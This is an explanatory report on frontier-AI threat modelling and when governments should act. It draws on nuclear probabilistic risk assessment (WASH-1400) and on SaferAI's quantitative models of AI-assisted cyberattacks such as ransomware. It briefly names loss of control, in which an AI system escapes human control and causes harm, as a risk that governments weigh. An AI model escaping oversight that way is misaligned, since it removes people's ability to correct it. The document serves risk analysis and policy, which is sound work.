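# Threat modelling for frontier AI and the timing of government action

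## What a threat model is and which decisions it can inform

Threat modelling for frontier AI means setting out, step by step, how the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of the day could lead to serious harm, and finding evidence for each step. The harms that governments and developers discuss most are cyberattacks on infrastructure, the spread of biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human control and causes damage on its own. The methods were in use before frontier AI existed. Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe each sequence of failures would be, rose to prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*).

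Much of the difficulty for a government is deciding when to act. A ministry that waits for clear proof of harm may find that its remedy takes three years to work, but acting on a vague fear may burden an industry needlessly or produce rules for the wrong danger. A threat model can help with this choice, but only if it contains the facts that the particular decision depends on, which vary from one decision to another.

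### Hazard, harm and risk

In the early days of the Society for Risk Analysis, a committee spent four years trying to define "risk", then gave up and advised each author to explain what he meant by it (Kaplan 1997, *The Words of Risk Analysis*). Recent work on AI risk builds on the definition in Kaplan and Garrick (1981), *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*.

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but not in a large liner. The hazard is the same in both cases, but the liner is a better safeguard. In AI, the hazard might be a model's ability to find flaws in software. The harm is the bad outcome itself, measured for example in deaths or dollars, and much has to happen before a hazard leads to harm.

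To state a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. Many people shorten this to "probability times consequence", which the two authors reject as misleading. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both amount to one expected death, but a health minister would prepare for them differently.

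Two further points in the 1981 paper matter for a technology with little history. First, critics of a well-known reactor study had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agree, and add a category for everything nobody has thought of, so that analysts must at least argue about how much probability to assign it. They also note that the objection applies equally to every alternative to building reactors, including doing nothing. Second, they use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, which they calibrate against a lottery, so calling an event 63.2% likely means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 1 to 632 from a well-mixed thousand. In this sense, a shortage of statistics is a reason to use probabilities, because there is no frequency to measure. For AI, such numbers often come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining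 estimates from specialists.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as two linked tasks, laying out the causal steps from hazard to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each pathway. In the paper's strict sense, a threat model is a risk model whose pathway includes an adversary who intends harm, such as a criminal or a terrorist. Elsewhere in AI policy, the term often covers any account of how AI could cause serious harm, including accidents and loss of control.

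### One chain, from actor to harm

The July 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious dangers to the country, includes a new scenario that can serve as the final harm in a threat model's chain of events. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes an attacker who enters a water company's control systems and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and a large population loses its water supply. Recovery could take months. An AI system might help the attacker at several steps, and assessing each step requires a different fact.

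| Step | Fact needed | Where it might come from |
|---|---|---|
| A group sets out to disrupt a water company | How many such groups exist, and how often they try today | Intelligence and police reporting |
| The group gets an AI system to help | Who can use the system, and how often its safeguards fail | Developers' records; tests in which specialists try to defeat the safeguards |
| The system helps to find and exploit a flaw | Success rates on software like the target's, with and without the system | Capability tests; controlled comparisons |
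| The group enters the control systems | The state of the company's defences, and how fast it repairs flaws | Inspections; incident reports |
| Malware takes control away from the operators | Whether staff can run the plant by hand | Exercises |
| People go without water | Population served, length of the outage, supply by tanker | Records of past outages; health data |

The table refers to a baseline and to uplift. The baseline is the level of risk without the AI system in question. Uplift is how much the system adds to that risk by raising an attacker's chance of success, the number of attempts or the damage done.

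Some invented figures show how the steps combine. Suppose that without AI, attackers make ten serious attempts on water companies over two years. One attempt in five gets into the control systems, and one entry in twenty causes a major outage. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of causing an outage, and the chance of at least one outage over the two years is about 9.6%. If an AI system doubles the rate of entry, that chance rises to about 18%. If the system also draws in less skilled groups, raising the number of attempts to twenty, it reaches 33%. But if the companies also train their staff to run the plants by hand, so that only one entry in a hundred causes an outage, the chance falls to 7.7%, which is lower than it was without AI, even though the AI system is as capable as before.

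A capability score is therefore an input to a risk model or a threat model and cannot be its output. A test result bears only on the third row of the table. It does not show who wants to attack, whether the safeguards hold or how well the plant copes. Its units are also correct answers, whereas a decision requires estimates of likelihood and harm. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at such capability measurements. They add that the scores are imperfect, since one benchmark usually reflects several abilities at once.

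One weakness of the arithmetic is that it treats attempts as independent, whereas real attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues point out, using phishing as an example, that the first hundred failures shape the next attempt, and that a model that ignores this will understate the chance of an eventual breach. Multiplying step by step is still useful for showing which fact changes the result most. In the plant example, the ability to run plants by hand matters more than the doubling of the attackers' success, and no test of an AI model would have revealed that.

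Estimates of risk are nonetheless much harder to trust than test scores. A risk threshold is a level of expected or probable harm treated as unacceptable, and a capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a stated response is due. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore favours using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. This conflicts less with Touzet and colleagues than it seems to. A capability threshold works as an alarm provided that somebody has modelled the rest of the chain and can explain why the alarm is set at that score. Who should choose the acceptable level of risk is a separate, political question.

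### Two formats for a risk profile

A risk profile summarises the modelling's findings, as of a stated date, on the likelihood, severity and uncertainty of each pathway. Ministers are more likely to see the profile than the model behind it, so much of what they can learn depends on its format.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment. It places 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios, on a grid with five levels of impact and five of likelihood. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands as under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Likelihood is assessed over five years for accidents and natural events, and over two years for malicious acts because those threats change faster. Impact ranges from minor to catastrophic and is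 based on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Every entry describes a "reasonable worst case", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

The scores for malicious risks are based on a small threat model. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied the 2023 edition, assessors weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage. They also rate their confidence in each score, and lines extending from the plotted points show the uncertainty.

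From this grid a minister can compare unlike dangers and decide what to prepare for first. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen stands at 5–25% with catastrophic impact. The attack on a water company has the same likelihood but a moderate impact, which Infosecurity Magazine translates as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. (The numbers are safer to use than the words. The magazine glosses the 5–25% band as "highly unlikely", while the official guide labels it "High".)

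The grid does not show the minister what part AI plays. Intent, capability and vulnerability are already combined into a single score, and the bands are wide. In the invented example above, the AI system nearly doubled the chance of an outage, from 9.6% to 18%, but both figures fall in the same square. The grid also does not show which step in the chain a new rule would interrupt. These omissions are deliberate. The Cabinet Office describes the underlying assessment as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning, meaning that hospitals and emergency services prepare for a loss of water whatever caused it. This suits emergency planners but is of little use to an official who must decide whether to regulate AI developers. The classified version may contain more detail.

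AI has no square of its own. The government distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events, from chronic risks, which weaken a country over years, and it counts AI as chronic. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers chronic risks separately, in 26 entries. Departments must show how chronic risks make acute events worse, and according to the 2026 guide, AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch. In February 2026, a parliamentary question raised the possibility of including loss-of-control scenarios in the next edition. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026) responded in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to this treatment of AI as a chronic risk.

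The report card that Wisakanto and colleagues propose starts with a single AI system. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they write scenarios and break them into steps. In a simple case, they multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that harm follows from the misuse. They then choose a band for severity, from one or more deaths at the lowest to 500 million or more at the highest, and a band for likelihood. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. A fixed table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

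The card records the system's name and version, the date, the assessors and their assumptions about the system. It gives the highest risk level in each group of aspects and overall, and it sorts the results under six kinds of social breakdown, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A minister could use it to see which part of a system's profile worries assessors most, and whether a new version scores worse than the last, provided assessors used the same method for both cards.

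However, a single risk level can cover very different risks. Level 4 covers both a one-in-ten or greater chance of an event that kills at least one person and a chance of between one in a million and one in 100,000 of an event that kills 40,000 or more. Kaplan and Garrick objected to this same confusion of frequent small losses with rare enormous ones. Reporting the maximum keeps the worst pathway from disappearing into an average, but it also gives a system with one scenario at level 6 the same headline level as a system with thirty. To remedy both problems, Wisakanto and colleagues supply a matrix that counts the scenarios in each combination of bands and a log of the reasoning behind them. They want people to read the card alongside these, so a minister who has only the card should ask for the matrix and the log.

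Even then, the card does not separate uplift from what would have happened anyway, because its levels express absolute risk. Its designers say future network models could explore marginal risk. When they described the tool, it was an alpha-stage spreadsheet in its first user tests, and full case studies were still to come.

### Three kinds of government action

Neither format links its scores to a decision. The government decisions at issue are to develop verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping to agreed rules on AI), to fund research, and to regulate. The table shows the usual pattern. Lead time is the time between a decision to act and the moment the action takes effect.

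| Action | Cost | Lead time | Reversibility | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing verification | Moderate, mostly public money | Years: design, testing, then acceptance by the other parties | High until an agreement depends on the tools | A plausible chain that one country cannot break alone, and reason to think the tools would arrive too late if work began after a crisis |
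| Funding research | From one grant upwards | Short to start, long and uncertain to finish | High: funding can lapse | An uncertain step whose value would change a later decision |
| Regulating | Modest for the state, larger for firms and users | Months for an emergency order, often years for a statute | Low: firms and agencies build around the rule | Uplift above a baseline, and reason to think the rule breaks the chain |

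Measures within each row vary. A duty to report incidents costs less than a licensing system, is easier to repeal, and can rest on weaker evidence. A research programme that builds a national laboratory is almost impossible to reverse. But the ordering holds in most cases, and it explains why an inconclusive threat model, such as one with a large gap at its third step, can be a poor basis for a ban but an excellent basis for a research grant. The UK has so far leaned towards research when describing its own position. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), a science minister, called the government's approach to emerging AI risks long-term and "science-led".

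Some would require much less evidence when the possible harm is extreme. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that decisions about global catastrophes should be based on the size of the harm and a reasoned, non-trivial plausibility, and that a lack of precise data calls for more precaution. But acting early risks fixing the wrong remedy in place, and Koessler and colleagues count avoiding "premature safety measures" among the benefits of defining limits by risk. The precautionary argument is a sound case for doing something early, but a much weaker guide to what to do. When the intermediate steps of a catastrophic scenario are unknown, a regulator has no specific step to target, although research and verification can begin without one. Whether better information is worth the delay requires a separate calculation.

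Lead times also limit which risk profiles are useful. Defence Online (2026) reported that the announcements accompanying the 2026 register included a public information campaign later that year, a large home defence exercise in 2027 and a consultation on changing the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The government also expected to deliver the medium-term commitments of its 2023 Biological Security Strategy by 2028, with £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. That is five years from strategy to delivery, but the register looks only two years ahead for malicious acts. A minister who began a five-year programme when an attack first rose on the register's grid would finish it three years after the period the score covered.

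One way round this is to set a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that starts a stated action once it is met. The condition would be based on a risk indicator, a measurable quantity such as a test score or a count of incidents. Lead time then determines how early the trigger must be met. If a rule needs eighteen months to take effect and officials expect a dangerous capability in twenty-four, they have six months to decide, and the indicator helps only if it moves within that time.

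## How the US nuclear regulator came to use a quantified accident model

Until the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, judged whether reactors were safe without calculating the odds of an accident. Its engineers listed "credible" accidents, such as a major rupture in the cooling system, and required designers to show that a plant could withstand them. Bartel (2016) calls this approach deterministic design in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the regulator. If other safeguards failed, a sealed containment building was meant to hold the radioactivity in.

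In 1966, experts reviewing plans for two large reactors recognised that a molten core might burn through its steel vessel and breach the containment. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) quotes Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, on what followed. Engineers could no longer claim that the worst accident would release nothing, so they had to argue that a disaster was possible but very unlikely, and they needed probabilities to do that.

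A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that a worst-case reactor accident would kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished 1965 update raised the figure to perhaps 45,000. One attempt to estimate the probability of the accidents in the update could rule out only rates above one per 500 reactor-years, which would still allow two accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another attempt gave a probability so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff considered these probability estimates useless.

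In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400, took three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. As Wellock shows, some commissioners wanted reassurance more than information. One, James Ramey, said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He relented in May 1973, when Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a core melt with serious health effects at one in a million.

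### Event trees and fault trees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation from the AEC in January 1975. Its *Reactor Safety Study*, published that year, combined two kinds of diagram, according to the study's summary. An event tree starts from an initial failure and runs forward, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the failure of a safeguard, and traces back to everything that could cause it. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches, so analysts can estimate how often a whole system will fail even if it has never failed.

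Some invented numbers show the method. Suppose a reactor springs a leak once in 100 years, and two cooling systems stand ready, either of which can save the core. Each fails in 10 of every 1,000 emergencies. Its fault tree gives three causes: the pump does not start (5 in 1,000), a worker has left a valve shut (4), or the power supply is down (1). Any one cause is enough, and for causes this rare the probabilities can simply be added. The core melts only if both systems fail, so those probabilities are multiplied:

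0.01 leaks a year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one core melt in a million years

The multiplication assumes that the two systems fail independently. If both draw on the same power supply, one power failure disables both. The chance that both fail is 0.001 from a power failure plus 0.009 × 0.009 from other causes, or about 0.00108, which makes core melts about eleven times as frequent.

| What happens after a leak | Cases per million reactor-years, separate power | Cases per million reactor-years, shared power |
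|---|---|---|
| First system works | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| First fails, second works | 99 | 89 |
| Both fail and the core melts | 1 | 11 |

Each system is as reliable as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to trace the wiring to find it.

Engineers had argued over this point before. General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed were less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, put the failure rate of emergency shutdowns at about one in 1,000, because he allowed for an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that could disable every backup at once. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

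Rasmussen's team knew of the problem but handled it badly. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) examined the team's estimate of the probability that three neighbouring control rods, the devices that stop the chain reaction, would all fail. If the rods failed independently, the probability was 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred disabled all three, it was 10⁻⁶. The team had no evidence for a value in between, so it multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹, hundreds of times lower than an ordinary average. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

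### What the study found, and what the regulator rejected

The final report estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. That was fifty times the one-in-a-million figure that regulators had long had in mind, although the team expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. In Wellock's account, most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure, rather than from the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had spent decades preparing for.

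Few people read past the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. It compared reactors with other dangers and concluded that non-nuclear accidents were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. It also calculated that, in a fleet of 100 reactors, an accident killing 1,000 or more people was about as likely as a meteor killing that many in an American population centre. The summary's charts counted only deaths soon after an accident, leaving out later cancers, and they set well-measured risks such as air crashes beside highly uncertain estimates for reactors.

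After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group judged the method sound but the execution poor. It called the report "inscrutable", its peer review inadequate and its margins of error greatly understated. It could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, because the errors ran in both directions. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated both kinds of error. The fire knocked out several supposedly independent safety systems, yet the study hardly included fire among the important causes of accidents. But the operators kept water in the reactor with a pump meant for another purpose, and the study did not account for such improvisation.

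In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism in a policy statement. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable, but supported wider use of the method wherever the data were good enough. Stephen Lewis (1979), a staff lawyer and not the reviewer, forwarded the statement to a licensing appeal board.

The attached papers also show that the model had so far had little effect. The AEC had told Congress that the study would help in deciding whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, the law on indemnity for nuclear accidents. But when NRC staff searched their files in late 1978, they found many mentions of the study and only a few licensing matters in which it had played a substantive part. Three of those matters needed reconsideration. One clear success came from a single branch of a tree, which showed that a check valve problem was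 the largest contributor to core melts in one of the two reactors studied. By 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it.

### Three Mile Island and the core damage benchmark

In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect what the study had found about small leaks, human error and minor disturbances. On 28 March 1979 all three combined in an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied cooling water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened and stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. As coolant escaped, misleading instruments led the operators to shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

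The accident restored the study's reputation, as the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts, though it vindicated only part of the work. Rasmussen's team had identified the right class of accident but had not foreseen operators turning off the pumps, and Bartel points out that the team had modelled a different reactor design. The accident also did not support the headline probability of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Large American reactors had operated for some 300 reactor-years by 1978, so at that rate the chance of any melt in that time was about 1.5%. However, a single accident cannot establish a rate, and Robert Budnitz, a member of the review group, said decades later that the study's frequencies were "more or less right".

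The NRC had a usable warning about small failures more than three years before the accident, but the warning came with an overall figure that few outsiders trusted, and people argued mostly about the figure. Change was slow even after the accident. The study had also identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988, thirteen years after the study was published. The NRC adopted a general policy of using probabilistic assessment in regulation in 1995.

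The NRC also came to use a benchmark for core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 100 reactors would average one case of core damage per century. The 1975 estimate was half the benchmark, or 1 in 20,000, but its stated margin of error was a factor of five either way. The range therefore ran from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 and included the benchmark. Lewis and colleagues thought that margin was too narrow. With this much uncertainty, the first model could not yet show that a plant met the benchmark, but it could already help engineers find weak valves.

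Core damage is an intermediate step in the accident model, and at Three Mile Island it caused no significant radiation dose to the public. It works as a benchmark because the rest of the model connects it to the release of radioactivity and to deaths. A capability threshold for AI similarly needs a risk model that connects it to harm. Rasmussen's team left the decision about how much risk to accept to "a broader segment of society", and Touzet and colleagues leave that decision for AI to policymakers.

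### How far the analogy with AI holds

A fault tree is in effect a reactor's blueprint redrawn to show how the parts can fail. Touzet and colleagues note that AI developers have no comparable blueprint, because training fits a system's internal structure to data and nobody designs it part by part. Rasmussen's team argued that it was unlikely to have missed an important reactor accident, because a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt. Analysts could therefore work backward from melting fuel. But serious harm from AI might come through a power grid, a laboratory or a bank, with no single event common to every path.

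The team could draw on failure rates and repair times for pumps, pipes and valves, many of them from other industries, and the data appendices of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* accept errors of around a factor of ten. Where there were no records, the team used expert judgement. Lewis and colleagues defended this by noting that the final odds at racecourses match the results remarkably well over the long run, but the people who set those odds have watched thousands of races. The reviewers advised extra caution where the experts had no experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. Experts also have no experience of much of the AI risk that worries governments most.

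Even good data on AI models would go out of date, because developers replace their leading models within months. Rasmussen's team faced a similar problem with reactors. It refused to multiply its result by the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000, because later plants would differ from those it had studied.

The most serious difference is that misuse involves an adversary. An attacker will look for the moment when a backup is out of service, choose the path with the best odds, and search for one weakness that several defences share. Shared causes of failure can also introduce errors into reactor calculations, but engineers can find them one by one without an opponent trying to exploit them. Past failure rates are therefore a weaker guide to misuse than to accidents.

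Those who favour the analogy answer that a poor first estimate can still be useful if its assumptions are written down. For this reason, SaferAI, a research organisation, uses WASH-1400 as a precedent for its own models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The history largely supports this argument. Epler could challenge General Electric's figure by naming causes it had left out, and the reviewers could redo the control-rod calculation because they could see the formula. Nobody could do the same with the AEC's earlier assurance that a disaster had an "exceedingly low" probability.

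Besides written assumptions, critics needed access, time and some power to force a revision. The NRC published a draft of a successor study in 1987, changed the analysis substantially after outside comments and then, by its own account, put a second version through two more peer reviews. According to the NRC committee, the commission requested this scrutiny because its policy on severe accidents would depend heavily on the results. Standards still varied. A working group reported in NRC (1994) on concerns that the agency's own staff used such assessments inconsistently. In a critique from about 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objected that the NRC made plant owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the work.

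Auditors also need new facts to check a model against. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a 1982 NRC study screened 19,400 reports of plant events and identified 52 as significant, ranking Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second. An AI regulator that wanted to improve its models in the same way would need a comparable supply of incident reports, including some on failures that did no harm.

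The nuclear regulator could also tolerate errors in its model because it never replaced physical barriers with probability estimates. In the late 1960s General Electric proposed relaxing containment requirements in return for more reliable emergency cooling. The AEC refused, though it softened the wording of its rules. At Three Mile Island the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and the containment building held back most of the radioactivity. Touzet and colleagues find the same mixture of firm guarantees and probabilistic estimates in all five industries they surveyed, and argue that firm guarantees are hard to give for AI systems because the systems are opaque. Other safeguards may therefore give less protection against an error in an AI risk model.

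The most useful precedent for a government with a rough first model of AI risk may be the advice Lewis and colleagues gave about an equally rough model of reactor accidents. They wanted the NRC to use the model immediately to set priorities for research and inspection, since that required only a sense of which failures mattered most. They wanted it used in rules only for the parts of a plant where officials judged, case by case, that the data were adequate.

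## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI published three papers that apply the approach of the 1975 reactor study to cyberattacks. Touzet and colleagues argued for risk modelling in general, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) set out a six-step procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine kinds of attack. All nine resulting models are threat models in the strict sense. For simplicity, the team measured harm in dollars a year, although it accepts that some attacks could also kill people.

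### Scenarios and factors

The team began by choosing scenarios. It sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, and classified attackers using a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC) from RAND, a research organisation. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, an OC3 group has about ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million, and OC5 operations are the top priorities of the most capable states. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to gain much from AI.

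| Scenario | Attacker | Method | Estimated damage with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | OC1 | Phishing emails, then altered payment details on a real invoice | Higher |
| Data theft | OC2 | Bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| Sale of access | OC2 | Phishing emails that install password-stealing software | Higher |
| Denial of service | OC3 | A flood of traffic that blocks a bank's or retailer's systems | Higher |
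| Ransomware, small business | OC3 | A break-in through a web application, then theft and encryption of data | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | The same | Lower |
| Sabotage, regional power utility | OC4 | A move from office computers to grid controls | Higher |
| Sabotage, multi-state power utility | OC4 | The same | Higher |
| Espionage, weapons maker | OC5 | Malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection | Lower |

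Seven of the nine estimates rise, but the team had already left out attacks that it expected AI to help very little. The count therefore doesn't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

The second step splits each scenario into four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team calculated an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each essential step. The steps came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that lists 14 tactics, from scouting a target to doing the final damage. The team kept the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack and treated each as either succeeding or failing.

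An invented example shows how the factors combine. Ten attackers make 20 attempts each in a year. Every attempt has three steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so 6% of attempts succeed. That makes 12 successes, and at $1 million each the damage is $12 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success at the last step, the damage rises fourfold, to $48 million. If defenders respond by halving the chance of success at the first step, the damage falls to $24 million, still twice the original figure.

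### A baseline for small-business ransomware

In the third step, the team estimated a baseline value for every factor, relying mostly on statistics from the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. These statistics came from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and the trade press. One specialist reviewed each baseline.

The small-business ransomware scenario shows how much judgement this took. A gang breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands payment. Murray and colleagues assumed that ten gangs, out of some 200 at this level of skill, fit the scenario. Each makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

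10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

About $650,000 of the cost per victim is for recovery and $165,000 is for ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The team got that average by multiplying a reported payment of $106,000 for firms of this size by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey. An error in the ransom figure would not matter much, since ransom is only a fifth of the cost per victim. The number of gangs matters more, because the whole result scales with it.

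The team made two rough checks. The figures imply ransom income of $210,000 a year for each gang member before costs, which seemed plausible. If everyone in the trade earned that much, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year; one estimate put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. Neither check covers recovery costs, which make up the other four-fifths of the damage.

### From test scores to attacks

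For the fourth step, the team examined more than twenty benchmarks and chose two as risk indicators. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. It has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways and merged the lists.

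Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks, though some factors are only loosely related to the benchmark used. BountyBench scores determine the estimates for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the early stages of the break-in. Cybench scores determine the estimates for how well the gang spreads through the victim's network and how large a ransom it gets, though the team concedes that ransom size probably has little to do with either test. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the scenarios depend on.

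The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The "state of the art" is the best AI of October 2025, and "saturated" is a hypothetical system that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. To place a real system on this scale, the team used the best BountyBench result available to it, from an OpenAI system that had solved five tasks. Counting from the easiest, these ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, and their ranks add up to 113. The team treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding the 15th would exceed 113. This method counts twelve tasks the system had not solved and leaves out three difficult ones that it had solved.

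No data connect a benchmark score to a gang's chance of breaking into a company, so the fifth step uses expert elicitation. The team followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts answer alone, compare their reasoning and then answer again. A pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried expert elicitation on one step of an attack. For the full ransomware scenario, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

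The experts had to imagine a gang with unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. For each factor, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 of these judgements per round. Between rounds, they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction).

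Experts also raised factors that no benchmark measures. Some said that the hardest part of entering the ransomware trade is winning acceptance from other criminals. The ransomware network LockBit, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that AI might help newcomers in lawless places to work alone with old, publicly available code. Most doubts about the number of attempts concerned how criminals would behave. AI would save gangs a lot of technical work, but they might not want the attention that many more attacks would bring.

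Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for the same factor, and another gave identical answers for every level of difficulty. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation averaged only 0.38, and for individual experts it varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

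This scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. At that price, all nine would cost $90,000, a small fraction of what the Reactor Safety Study cost. A government could easily afford this but might struggle to recruit enough experts, since about four in five of those approached did not take part.

### Combining the estimates

The sixth step combines the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, with a probability distribution for each. In each run of a process called Monte Carlo sampling, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because each run uses only one expert's answers, the results preserve the disagreement between experts.

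For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the expert panel with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five different specialists. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. The team tested this method on the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both the experts and Claude. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Claude also sometimes gave a smaller uplift for an AI system that could do a harder task, which makes no sense because such a system could do all the easier tasks too.

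The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the damage came from this process. One explanation in the language model's answers was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Another cause was statistical. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the team used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

In a made-up example, the baseline estimate for a factor is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If the language model then raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to between 8 and 20, the mean falls to 12.7, so the expected damage almost halves even though the best guess has risen by a fifth. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way, so the two falls are not evidence that AI protects large companies or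 weapons makers.

### What the ransomware model found

Both kinds of estimator put damage from small-business ransomware higher with late-2025 AI than with no AI, and higher still at saturation. The language model's estimates for individual factors show where much of the increase came from.

| | No AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
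| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Annual damage at 200 attempts per gang | $102 million | about $240 million | about $470 million |

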